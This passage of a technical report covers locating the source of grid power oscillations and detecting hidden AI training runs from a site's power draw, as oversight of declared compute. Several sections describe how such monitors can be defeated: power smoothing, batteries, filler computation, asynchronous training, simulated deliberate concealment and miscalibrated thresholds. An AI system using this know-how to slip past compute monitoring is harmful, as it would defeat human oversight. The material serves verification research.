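A supplies 0.47, B absorbs 0.06 and the generators absorb 0.41. The measurement at bus 2 shows that the source is across the line, at A, so the operator could find it even without a PMU at A's delivery point. B's demand oscillates at the same frequency as A's, but the negative sign shows that B is responding to the oscillation and helping to damp it.

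A positive sign can indicate that a load has a repeating computing cycle, but it can also indicate controls that weaken the damping of a natural mode, as Maslennikov and Litvinov note for generators. A data center with unstable UPS controls could appear as a source even if its computing load were steady.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real lines have resistance, and some loads draw less power when voltage falls. In the opposite sign convention that Chevalier and colleagues use, a load with a fixed electrical resistance absorbs W at a rate of

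2GΩ |V_i| |V_r| sin(θ_r − θ_i)

Here G is its conductance, Ω is the oscillation frequency in radians per second, and the remaining terms are the sizes and phases of the swings in the real and imaginary parts of the voltage. The sine can be positive or negative, so the same load can appear to be a source in one oscillation and absorb W in another. This happened near Boston in 2018, when a group of loads appeared to be a source in 17 oscillations over about a month. The oscillations had frequencies between 0.195 and 0.576 Hz, which is within the frequency range of training iterations.

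*A Passivity Interpretation of Energy-Based Forced Oscillation Source Location Methods* (Chevalier, Vorobev and Turitsyn, 2019) proves that no fixed quadratic energy function makes every non-source component of a standard grid model with line resistance absorb energy or stay neutral, so another formula of the same general kind cannot fix the problem. The paper also gives a calculation that predicts where the dissipating energy flow (DEF) method will work on a given grid, without simulating each oscillation.

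Maslennikov and colleagues suggest comparing only the DEF values of generators, which avoids false results from resistive loads. This is sensible when nearly all known sources are generators, as in their data, but it would prevent the method from identifying a data center as the source. DEF should work better for server power supplies than for heaters, because server power supplies draw nearly constant power when the voltage changes slightly.

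### The cross-power spectral density method

Osipov, Konstantinopoulos and Chow (2021), in *Cross Power Spectral Density based Approach for Locating Oscillations in Power Systems*, use the same voltages and powers but analyze them by frequency. A Fourier transform gives the size and phase of each signal's swing. Multiplying one result by the complex conjugate of another gives their cross-power spectral density (CPSD). For voltage angle and active power, this is

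S_θP = F(θ)* F(P)

The imaginary part of the cross-spectrum is positive when the power swing leads the angle swing, which means the source is behind the measuring point. In the example above, the angle at bus 2 swings by 0.04 radians and A's power leads it by 150°, so the imaginary part is 15 × 0.04 × sin 150° = 0.30. Multiplying by half the angular frequency, π/2, gives 0.47, which matches the DEF result. Follum shows that the full DEF formula is also a combination of two cross-spectra.

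Osipov and colleagues also calculate the CPSD for voltage magnitude with reactive power and with active power. If the angle result is the largest, they attribute the oscillation to a generator's speed control, a cyclic load or the sending end of a high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) link. Otherwise, they suspect a generator's voltage control or the receiving end of an HVDC link. The branch whose CPSD has the largest imaginary part leads to the source unless the network has loops, in which case they look for the bus with the largest total outflow.

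The method needs a map of the network but no band-pass filter, and it works well when a load's active power depends on voltage. Like a spectrogram, it needs a long window of data to separate nearby frequencies.

### The interharmonic method

The sidebands that a power swing adds to the 60 Hz current are also called interharmonics, because they lie between whole-number multiples of 60 Hz. In *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data*, Xu and Xu (2026) look for the site that supplies power at these frequencies. They adapted an earlier method, which used waveforms, to work with PMU data.

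The method first estimates the oscillation frequency, f_os, from the phasor magnitudes and assumes sidebands at 60 − f_os and 60 + f_os. It then fits a model of the waveform to one oscillation cycle at a time. The model has six unknowns, two for the 60 Hz wave and two for each sideband. Three phasors are enough in theory, but at least six are recommended, ideally covering one or two cycles. For a 0.5 Hz oscillation, a PMU that reports 60 times a second produces 120 phasors per cycle.

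The fitted voltages and currents give the power at each sideband. An ordinary load draws power at 60 Hz, so it is a source of the oscillation if sideband power flows out of it. A generator is a source if its sideband power flows in the same direction as its 60 Hz power. If there are several sources, comparing their sideband power ranks them. The method assumes that the engineer has chosen the right sidebands, but a 15 Hz oscillation in phasor data could come from an interharmonic at 15, 45 or 75 Hz.

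Xu and Xu report field cases of a 3.5 Hz oscillation at a wind farm and a 15 Hz oscillation at a solar farm. In both, the method identified the site as a source, which the utilities confirmed. They calculated the phasors from recorded waveforms to imitate a PMU's output. The earlier waveform version also worked on loads with variable-speed motor drives. Neither test involved a data center or an oscillation at a frequency typical of AI training.

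### How well the methods have performed

Maslennikov and colleagues report that DEF passed all 23 cases in a library of simulated oscillations, 9 natural and 14 forced. It also passed more than 30 real cases from New England and two from western North America. By late 2020, the New England system had automatically processed more than 1,200 alerts, and ISO New England (2020) reports that it was correct every time the source was known. Almost all of this evidence concerns generators, and the system's accuracy is unknown for alerts whose source was never confirmed.

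Source identification can be less reliable when there are several sources or weak signals. In a simulation from NASPI (2016) with two generators causing the oscillation, an energy-based method identified only one. Follum ran 100 trials with random noise for each of ten simulated generator oscillations. The software identified the correct source in every trial for the five larger oscillations. For the smaller ones, the success rate was 97–100% in four cases and 63–72% in the fifth, depending on how the software estimated DEF.

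*Real time identification of power system oscillation sources using DEF method* (2026) reported 100% accuracy on simulations and applied the method to 18 past events in northeastern Thailand.

The 2021 contest compared methods on 13 simulated oscillations in a 240-bus model of the western grid. Two of the 21 teams, including Osipov's, tied for first place with 110 points, and the lowest score was 17. Energy-based methods generally did best, but some teams that used them scored poorly, so the details of the software mattered. Case 11 is the closest of the 13 to a data center because its source was a load, although the organizers did not model a data center.

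*A Data-Driven Forced Oscillation Locating Method for Power Systems with Inverter-Based Resources* (Cai, Pierrou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that fits equations to measurements and keeps only the few terms that matter, and compares it with DEF and CPSD. The table shows how often each method identified the correct bus in simulations.

| Source of the oscillation | Cases | DEF | CPSD | Cai and colleagues' method |
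|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants, constant frequency | 27 | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| Either end of an HVDC link | 9 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Wind and solar plants, frequency changing every 5 seconds | 9 | 9 when analyzed at 0.379 Hz, 4 at 1.27 Hz | 8 when analyzed at 0.379 Hz, 5 at 1.27 Hz | 9 |
| Conventional generators | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The cases with changing frequency are relevant to training because the length of an iteration can drift. A training run would not normally jump between three frequencies every few seconds, so this test is probably harsher than real training. The new method did best overall, but its equations cover only generators and inverters, so it would need an extension to identify a data center as the source.

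None of these tests gives a success rate for data centers. The Dominion investigation described earlier, which traced a swing to one of a site's two supplies, is a single field example. Khan and colleagues describe how GE Vernova has extended its location software to data-center connections, but their slides give no results from real sites.

### Several sites in one training run

If developers split one training run across several sites, there may be several true sources at exactly the same frequency. Krajacic and colleagues calculate the combined effect of two synchronized data centers at one point on the grid. If they would separately cause swings of g₁ and g₂, the total is

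√(g₁² + g₂² + 2g₁g₂ cos Δφ)

where Δφ is the phase difference between their effects. Two equal swings double when they coincide and cancel when they are half a cycle apart. At 0.5 Hz, a delay of one second at one site is enough to turn one result into the other.

*Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* (Ko and Zhu, 2026) covers larger numbers of sites. It calculates a worst case, in which the swings align perfectly, and a statistical case, in which their timing is random. Random timing makes the combined swing much smaller, as it does with servers at a single site. Ko and Zhu also find that moving load swings to less sensitive parts of the grid can greatly reduce the oscillation without reducing the total swing at the sites. Neither study tries to locate the sources.

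Timing also affects DEF. Suppose that B in the earlier example has no battery response and instead runs part of A's job, with a swing of 10 MW at the same 0.5 Hz. If the generators respond as before, the results are:

| When B's demand peaks | DE from A | DE from B |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as A's | +0.73 | +0.48 |
| 0.5 seconds before A's | +1.02 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 seconds after A's | −0.14 | +0.77 |

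Both sites drive the oscillation in all three cases, but DEF identifies both only when their power swings coincide. In the other two cases, the frequency swing mostly reflects one site's demand, and the other site's power swing is out of step with it, so that other site appears to absorb W. Sites that wait for each other at every iteration should normally swing nearly together, which makes DEF more likely to identify both. Separate jobs are easier to distinguish if their iteration frequencies differ, because an analyst can examine each frequency separately.

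Other methods may handle several sources better. In *Data-driven Forced Oscillation Localization using Inferred Impulse Responses*, Liu, Zhu and Kekatos use data from normal operation to learn how the grid responds to a disturbance at each location, then use those responses to infer the sources of a forced oscillation. Their method doesn't need a detailed grid model.

### Missing PMUs, clock errors and fast oscillations

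Without a PMU at each delivery point, an operator can often narrow an oscillation's source to a group of loads but not identify the individual load. In July 2017, a 1.13 Hz oscillation began during a routine test at a New England power plant that had no PMU. Measurements on nearby high-voltage lines narrowed the source to a small group of plants that included the correct one. In a cluster of data centers, similar measurements might narrow the source only to a substation that supplies several customers.

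Some methods need less data. The mode-angle method compares the phase of the oscillation in frequency or voltage at different places, because W generally flows from areas where the swing comes earlier to areas where it comes later. EPRI (2022) describes a tool that uses this method without power measurements or a network map. The tool gives the mode-angle result an intermediate weight and the size of the swing a lower one. *Identifying Sources of Oscillations Using Wide Area Measurements* (2015) uses a few voltage phasors and no current measurements.

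A constant clock error doesn't change the DEF result, because DEF multiplies power and frequency from the same PMU and the error shifts both equally. The mode-angle method compares separate PMUs, so an error of 0.1 seconds in one of them shifts the phase of a 0.5 Hz oscillation by 18°. Combining SCADA power readings with PMU frequency data is riskier, because a one-second delay in the SCADA record is half a cycle at 0.5 Hz and would change A's result in the first example from +0.47 to −0.47.

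Faults inside a PMU can also cause false alarms. Maslennikov and colleagues describe one in which the current angle had stopped updating, which made the calculated power appear to oscillate. Follum calculates frequency from the voltage angle because manufacturers' frequency estimates vary. The interharmonic method is very sensitive to small deviations from 60 Hz in the grid frequency and to which moment in the measured cycle the time stamp represents.

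The choice of PMU filter rarely changed the result in the 2021 contest. When the organizers varied the mix of P- and M-class PMUs in one case, 11 of the 13 submissions they tested gave the same answer each time. Xu and Xu conclude that phasor data are not adequate for their method when the oscillation is above about 20 Hz, so the method could not be used with phasor data on the 23 Hz oscillation in Texas.

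Faster oscillations require waveform data, and the methods for locating their sources are newer. *Identification of Sub/Super-Synchronous Control Interaction Paths Using Dissipative Energy Flow* (2025) extends DEF to control interactions at frequencies below and above the grid frequency. *Synthetic Point-on-Wave Dataset for Benchmarking Subsynchronous Oscillation Source Localization Techniques* (Gill Estevez, Maslennikov and Wang, 2026) provides simulated waveforms for comparing such methods.

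### From a connection point to a customer

At best, these methods identify the point where a periodic load connects to the grid. The utility can then look up the account holder, but the measurements do not show which tenant's equipment caused the oscillation or what that equipment was doing. Even the CPSD method's test for source type puts cyclic loads in the same category as generator speed controls. Krajacic and colleagues list arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators among the large pulsating loads that caused similar problems in the past.

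Krajacic and colleagues also point out that grid operators already know where large data centers are. For oversight, location methods are therefore most useful for identifying which known site is driving a swing, or for finding an undeclared periodic load. If a site has a PMU at its delivery point, an investigator can see a 0.5 Hz swing there directly and needs DEF only to check whether the site is driving the oscillation or responding to it.

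## Telling training from other computing by its power draw

There is good evidence that synchronous training makes a site's power rise and fall at a frequency that persists for the whole run and drifts only slowly. Most online inference services have no such frequency. However, finding one is not enough on its own to identify training, because other loads also have regular cycles.

Kimpson and colleagues built a detector based on this argument that needs only a site's total power. They tested it on simulated data because measurements of whole AI facilities are mostly proprietary.

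### Following a frequency that drifts

The iteration frequency of a real training run drifts because every iteration waits for the slowest GPU. One overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole job for tens of seconds to hours, and temperature changes over a day also shift training speed by 1–2%. In a spectrum of the whole record, this drift spreads the power swing across many frequencies and flattens its peak. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a weak signal as its frequency changes.

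The detector starts with a spectrogram. A five-minute record at 20 readings a second contains 6,000 readings. The software subtracts their average, cuts the record into 16-second frames that overlap by half, and calculates a spectrum for each frame:

S(k,t) = |Σ w(m) x(tH + m) e^(−j2πkm/M)|²

Here x is the power minus its average, t is the frame number and k is the frequency step. The weights w fade out the readings at each frame's edges. Each frame has M = 320 readings and starts H = 160 readings after the previous one. This gives 36 frames with frequencies 0.0625 Hz apart, and the detector uses the 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

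The next step, normalization, compares each frequency with the others in the same frame:

L(k,t) = ln S(k,t) − ln S_med(t)

S_med is the median strength over the 23 frequencies. A frequency with ten times the median strength has L = 2.3 whether the site draws 20 MW or 200 MW.

The software then looks for the best path through the spectrogram, choosing one frequency k_t in each frame. It adds up the values of L along the path and subtracts a penalty for jumps:

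V = (1/N) max [Σ L(k_t,t) − λ Σ |k_t − k_(t−1)|]

N is the number of frames and λ = 1, so a move of 0.0625 Hz between frames subtracts one point from a path's score. If a training frequency with L = 2.3 moves by one step, following it adds more than the move subtracts. Jumping from 0.5 to 1.25 Hz to follow a random peak would subtract 12 points, more than a brief peak would add. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method, finds the best of the 23³⁶ possible paths without checking them all.

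Even pure noise has a best path, so the detector needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set it at about 0.91, the score that only 1% of simulated records without a main training run exceed. One of their inference records scored 0.73. If a training swing had L = 2.3 throughout and moved by one step six times, it would score 2.3 − 6/36 ≈ 2.1.

### Detection rates in simulation

The simulated training runs use Ko and Zhu's model, with iteration frequencies of 0.5–1.5 Hz and a power drop of about 30% during communication. One main job takes 90% of the computing power; four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison records, inference replaces the main job and the small jobs stay.

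At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found every training run when the frequency's typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less. It found 96% when the drift was 1.5 Hz, which is far more drift than an ordinary run should show. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift, 59% with 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz. An idealized test, given the average spectra of both kinds of record, found every run, so a better algorithm could add at most four percentage points. Deliberate concealment was possible in some simulated cases but required a large amount of extra computation.

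Each setting used 200 records without a main training run, and the threshold allowed two false alarms among them. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

Even an exact 1% would be too high for a monitor that runs all day. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an innocent site would set off about three false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They give each one a p-value, which is roughly the share of 5,000 training-free windows that scored at least as high, and convert it to

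e = 1/(2√p)

The monitor multiplies these values together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that outscores all 5,000 has e ≈ 35, so two in a row are enough to raise an alarm. A window with a middling score has e ≈ 0.7 and lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, this rule raised three false alarms. Its guarantee assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. That assumption may not hold at a real site where the same pump or controller cycles for weeks.

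### Which existing instruments are fast enough

Kimpson and colleagues varied the sampling rate and averaging window to find the least capable meter that would work. The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The detection rate was 94% with half-second averaging and 32% with one-second averaging, which completely removes a 1 Hz swing. Detection also fell, to 45–63%, when equipment between the chips and the meter suppressed 90–100% of the variation around 1.0–1.2 Hz.

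Two readings a second can represent variations only up to 1 Hz, but the detector also found training runs whose power varied at 1–1.5 Hz. This was possible because the simulated meter had no anti-aliasing filter, so a 1.3 Hz swing appeared at 0.7 Hz, still within the search band. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. The faster, filtered meter is safer on a real grid because, without a filter, a fast oscillation from faulty equipment could also appear in the band.

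| Instrument | Fast enough? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public hourly data and interval revenue meters | No | Averaging removes the swing |
| SCADA, every 1–5 seconds | No, for most of the assumed 0.5–1.5 Hz range | Too few readings, often with uncertain timing |
| PMU, 30 or more reports a second | Yes | Its current measurement must cover the site alone |
| Point-on-wave recorder | Yes | Most record only after a trigger, and not for five minutes |

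At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Aliasing explains most of that figure. Swings at 0.5–0.7 and 1.3–1.5 Hz appear at 0.3–0.5 Hz, inside the detector's search band, while those at 0.7–1.3 Hz appear below 0.3 Hz, outside it. About 40% of the assumed frequencies therefore remain detectable. At one reading every two seconds, the detector did no better than chance.

A PMU that reports at least 30 times a second easily meets the requirement. At 30 reports a second, the longer of the standard's two reference filters averages over only 0.32 seconds. Placement is the harder condition, because a PMU on a shared line records a combined load, and one that measures only voltage cannot measure the site's power.

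The search band may be too narrow for real training. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses iteration times of one to ten seconds, or 0.1–1 Hz, and any iteration longer than about 3.3 seconds has its main frequency below the band. The 0.2 Hz cycle that was the most common pattern in Dominion's year of phasor data is also below the band. The detector might still pick up that cycle's harmonics at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz, but the published tests do not cover this case. Longer frames could extend the band downward. A 16-second frame holds almost five cycles at 0.3 Hz, and a frame would have to last 48 seconds to hold as many at 0.1 Hz. A five-minute record would then have only 11 frames, so the detector would need a longer record.

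### Whether inference has a regular cycle

Inference for a chatbot or search service has no regular rhythm shared across servers. Krajacic and colleagues add that an operator may spread inference over smaller groups of synchronized servers, which makes any shared swing in power smaller.

Offline inference works through a stored queue with no user waiting, for example to grade thousands of test answers or summarize an archive. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) analyzed measured power profiles and found that the power draw of both training and offline inference varies mostly over 1–10 seconds, while that of online inference varies mostly over 10–100 seconds and longer. Variation over 1–10 seconds need not be periodic, but large batch jobs can have a regular cycle, as noted earlier. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a group of servers that only processes prompts can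 also have a regular cycle under constant load.

Their own detection rates do not include this kind of inference. They wrote the inference model from published descriptions of how serving software works and did not check it against measured power. It consists of random variation between 0.1 and 4 Hz, a slow change in the strength of that variation, and short bursts when prompts arrive. The model is a harder test than a real site because it treats all inference as a single system whose variations do not average out, but it is also too easy because nothing in it repeats regularly.

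### Other loads that look like training

To see what else would set off an alarm, Kimpson and colleagues built three classifiers that use the shape of the power record as well as the path score. All three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly. The table shows their results on seven other loads at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Simulated load | Training? | Records classed as training |
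|---|---|---|
| Full training steps whose results the software discards | No | 100% |
| Calculating parameter changes without applying them | No | 97–100% |
| A non-AI program with a training-like cycle | No | 100% |
| A power controller that cycles at 0.4 Hz | No | 100% |
| Inference requests that arrive in regular bursts | No | 100% |
| Training that shares the meter equally with other work | Yes | 100% |
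| Asynchronous training with drifting, slipping timing | Yes | 47–100% |

Some of these results follow from how the researchers made the loads. The non-AI program, for example, is the training model with more gradual changes between high and low power. But even outside the simulation, if two activities produce the same power record, no analysis of that record can tell them apart. A faster or more accurate meter would help only if it revealed a difference in their power draw.

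How much this weakens the evidence depends on how common such loads are. Suppose 10 of 100 large sites are training and the detector performs as it did in simulation, finding 96% of training runs. If no other site has a regular cycle, about one non-training site sets off an alarm, and 91% of the alarms are correct. If five of the other 90 sites run periodic loads, those five also set off alarms, and the share of correct alarms falls to about 62%.

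An inspector can remove some of these false positives in advance. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of frequencies that come from their own instruments, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each facility, covering the cycles of its power controllers and cooling equipment. Compiling it would require access to the site. It would also help if operators declared what their sites run. If an operator declares that a site runs only online inference, a steady 0.8 Hz swing in its power draw is a reason to ask for job logs, although it does not show that the declaration is false.

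### Sensors on or near the chips

Measurements closer to the hardware can separate training from inference more directly. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, at about ten million samples a second. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. The most useful clue was the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the current is quieter than during the calculations before it.

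Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that NVIDIA chips already provide. Once a second, they recorded nine quantities: power, temperature, two clock speeds, two measures of how busy the chip was, memory in use, and data flow in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 3%. It also worked on GPU models left out of its training data.

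In a third study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that needs no examples of training. It records an H200's current while the GPU runs the work an operator has declared, then flags anything that looks different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 training episodes placed within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. All the AI workloads used one small, 168-million-parameter model.

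That method depends on a complete record of the declared work. When the reference recordings contained only token generation, the alarm was on for almost all of the chip's idle time. The failure was worse when idle time was missing from the recordings that defined normal work but present in those that set the alarm threshold. The threshold then rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, with no sign of a problem. Kimpson recommends testing whether any such monitor detects known training.

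None of these accuracy figures applies to a meter at the delivery point. The facility detector relies on thousands of GPUs pausing together to exchange results, which a single GPU running alone does not do. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the iteration cycle changed a draw of about 370 W by only 0.4%. The two approaches therefore use different physical effects, and success with one is little evidence that the other will work.

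The probe also measures detail that a facility meter misses. It does not respond directly to current changes slower than 34 Hz, so identifying the workload depends on faster ripples and how their strength changes over time. Gargiulo and Kulp found that a much lower sampling rate hardly affected accuracy, which was still 95% at 38,000 samples a second. But that rate is more than 300 times that of a PMU reporting 120 times a second, and power supplies and the combined load of thousands of chips would blur the ripples before they reached the substation.

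Rahman and Tajdari's one-second readings are slower than the minimum for the facility detector, but they come from each chip and include memory use and data flow, while a facility meter gives only total power. Adding up power loses information even within one computer. When Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with a plug-in meter on a desktop computer, the correlation for ordinary workloads was 0.90 rather than 1 because the rest of the computer also used power.

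Processing a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference. That difference does not help identify training at the delivery point, because the meter there cannot measure how much text the site processed. Knowing how many calculations the chips perform per byte of memory traffic is not enough either. In tests on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training setups fell within training's range on that measure.

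Access is the main drawback of chip-level sensing. An inspector would need probes on many GPUs, or a guarantee that the operator could not alter the chips' own readings, whereas the utility's instruments are already outside the building.

### Mixed workloads and asynchronous training

Many sites run training and inference at once, so whether the training swing stands out depends on how the rest of the load varies. At a site with 10,000 servers that each vary by 1 kW, 1,000 servers training one model in step would swing the load by about 1 MW, while the other 9,000, serving users independently, would add a combined variation of about 95 kW. A training job on a tenth of the servers could therefore produce a clear frequency in the site's power draw, provided that the inference servers do vary independently and the cooling equipment does not cycle at a similar pace.

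A detection is harder to interpret when some training is allowed. A site might have permission to fine-tune models or to train below a legal size limit, and these jobs also produce regular power swings. The detector reports only the best path, so it does not count the jobs or measure their size. Total energy, the obvious second clue, limits hidden computation only weakly, as Kimpson and colleagues showed in a separate study. The Synchronization Index is meant to find sites whose loads move together, so it would not separate the jobs within one site.

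In asynchronous training, GPUs do not all wait for one another at each iteration, so their power drops need not coincide and the detector loses the shared pause it depends on. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous training can make a model less accurate or slow its progress, which is one reason why large runs have been mostly synchronous. They still urge software designers to develop less synchronous methods, because these would strain the grid less. If designers do so, the first of the three claims will become less reliable for reasons unrelated to oversight.

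The asynchronous run in the table above still had iterations, but their timing was irregular. One of the three classifiers detected it every time, while the other two detected it only 59% and 47% of the time. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their detector works on training without synchronized iterations. Reinforcement learning may be hard to detect for a similar reason, since much of the work is inference and the time needed to generate answers varies.

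### When operators smooth power for the grid

Operators already have strong reasons to remove the swing that the detector looks for. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and grid companies are introducing the limits described earlier. The table compares methods that operators have used or simulated.

| Method | Cost | Effect on the swing |
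|---|---|---|
| Filler computation, Microsoft | Slows training by less than 5% and wastes energy | Can keep a GPU at its full rated power |
| Filler computation, Meta | Slows training by less than 3% | Removed the visible pulses from a large cluster |
| Minimum power setting on GB200 GPUs | 10.5% more energy in one simulation | Leaves a range of at least 20% of rated power |
| Batteries or capacitors in the racks | Extra equipment and space, but little wasted energy | Can flatten the load if large enough |

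*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs and reports that smoothing "completely mitigated" the training pulses. The site's power-monitoring system reads the most important equipment every three seconds at best, which is too slow to follow a one-second cycle. If the result is based on that system's readings, a PMU at the delivery point might still detect a small remaining swing.

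Smoothing is becoming a standard feature. NVIDIA says its GB300 racks combine a power cap, energy storage and filler computation. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a software version that the company has used on real training jobs. Oracle prefers software partly because it expects the built-in smoothing in some NVIDIA racks to wear out in one to two years. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, consider the lifetime of the GB200 feature reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years. They say only real use will settle the question.

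A training run could smooth its power draw enough to meet ERCOT's proposed 10 MW limit and still be obvious in PMU data. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* estimates that 100,000 H100s would produce a 66.7 MW swing if their power fell to idle in each iteration. Cutting that by 85% would bring it down to 10 MW. If the same number of GPUs served users independently and each varied by 0.3 kW, their combined variation would be about 0.1 MW, a hundred times smaller than the smoothed training swing.

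Some designs target particular frequencies. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a battery with a supercapacitor, which charges and discharges faster, and focuses on power swings near the grid's natural frequencies. Many of those frequencies lie within the detector's search band, so this approach could remove the main training frequency while leaving some faster variation.

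*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) describes a way to smooth a site's total load without storage, by delaying some jobs slightly so that their peaks do not coincide. Each job's own power swing stays the same, so a meter on an internal feeder that supplies only one job could still record it.

If a battery absorbed the whole swing, the detector would find nothing at the delivery point. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the battery and the computers, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge once per iteration to keep the site's load flat. This works with a battery that serves a whole building or row of racks. If the storage is inside the racks, the meter has to go there too. Filler computation flattens the load within the GPUs, so moving the meter closer would not reveal the swing.

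## Operating data from demand response programs

Besides smoothing a training job's second-to-second swings, some operators agree to cut a site's total load for hours at a time when the grid is short of power. These cuts last long enough for a billing meter to record. They also produce data that ordinary metering lacks, such as how much the site promised to cut, when it received the instruction to cut and how closely it complied.

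### Three arrangements

Demand response programs pay customers to use less electricity on request. PJM's *Demand Response* page describes a voluntary program that pays customers through curtailment service providers, companies that enroll sites and submit their data to PJM.

A controllable load works more like a power plant. ERCOT's dispatch software directly instructs the load to consume more or less (Butler, 2026, *ERCOT Operations*).

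A customer can also accept curtailment as a condition of connection. A utility may have enough capacity for a new site in all but a few hours of the year, and it can connect the site sooner if the customer agrees to cut load in those hours. GridLab's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Pathways* (2026) lists the Provisional Controllable Load Resource, a new category in Texas, among the state's responses to the rush of large loads seeking connection.

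### What PJM, ERCOT and a California utility record

PJM has two main programs. In load management, a site commits to cut its load whenever PJM calls on it. In economic demand response, a site offers reductions when the price makes them worthwhile. In February 2026, the two programs covered 21,243 sites and 9,778 MW (McAnany, 2026, *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report*).

The provider registers each site's capability and the type of equipment it will control, under rules in PJM's *Manual 11* (2013). It also chooses a business category, but the list in PJM's *Manual 11* (2018) has none for data centers, so a data center could be listed under "Services". PJM's *2025 Load Response Activity Report* (2025) counts reductions from data centers with cryptocurrency mining as "plug load". An investigator searching the register could therefore fail to recognize a data center.

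*Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) gives the notice times for July 2, 2026, a day of record demand. At 11:30 a.m., PJM told sites with a two-hour lead time to cut load by 1:30 p.m. Sites in Dominion's zone with a 30-minute lead time got their notice at 3:45 p.m. Providers expected an average reduction of 6,113 MW across PJM, but the meter data for checking compliance were not due until September 14. PJM published the event times within a week in *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026), but only by zone.

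To measure a reduction, the provider or grid operator needs a baseline, an estimate of what the site would have used without the instruction:

reduction = baseline − metered load

Orange & Rockland's *Customer Baseline Load Procedure* (2015), which follows New York's rules, uses average hourly consumption. PJM offers several methods. Its *FERC Order 745 Implementation Details* (2012) normally allowed an alternative method without special review if that method's typical error over 30 test days was no more than 20% and lower than the standard method's. For a 100 MW load, a 20% error is 20 MW. Errors should be much smaller for data centers with steady loads, but may not be for a site whose jobs start and stop unpredictably.

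ERCOT depends less on baselines for controllable loads because it sends them a target and follows their response in real time. ERCOT calls on sites in its slower emergency response service when reserves fall below 3,000 MW, and they must cut their load within 10 or 30 minutes, depending on the type of contract. All of these loads exchange data and instructions with ERCOT through a company called a qualified scheduling entity.

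| Data | PJM load management | ERCOT controllable load |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled capacity | Promised reduction, with the method and lead time | Range over which the site can change its load |
| Baseline | Estimated load without the event | Less important, because the instruction is a target |
| Telemetry | Meter data submitted weeks later | Real-time readings |
| Instructions | Times of notice, start and release | A new target, normally every five minutes |
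| Response time | 30, 60 or 120 minutes | Visible in the telemetry |
| Measured reduction | Baseline or committed level compared with metered load | Target compared with actual load |
| Reason for a shortfall | Requires an explanation from the site or provider | Requires an explanation from the site or scheduling entity |
| Who receives the data | The provider, then PJM | The scheduling entity and ERCOT |

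PJM requires more frequent readings from sites that provide synchronized reserve, which must respond quickly when a power plant fails. PJM's *Manual 11* (2014) required readings at least once a minute around each event, submitted within two business days. One-minute readings are frequent enough to show how a site reduces its load.

Silicon Valley Power, the municipal utility in Santa Clara, California, has an agreement with Emerald AI, whose software adjusts computing work to suit the grid. The City of Santa Clara describes a pilot at a multi-megawatt data center where NVIDIA runs AI workloads. The utility sends signals at times of peak load, and the software lowers the site's power while protecting the most important jobs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026), sites that commit to verified flexibility can get faster and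 larger connections. The utility needs to know the committed reduction and how the site responded to each signal, but it doesn't need the list of jobs that the software uses. Emerald AI and its customer therefore probably hold the most detailed record of the computing.

### The Phoenix trial

The most detailed public account of an AI cluster's response is *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025), which describes tests of Emerald AI's software on 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The partners were NVIDIA, the local utility Salt River Project, and EPRI, a power-industry research institute. The results later appeared in *Nature Energy*, according to Latitude Media's *Emerald AI Integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex*.

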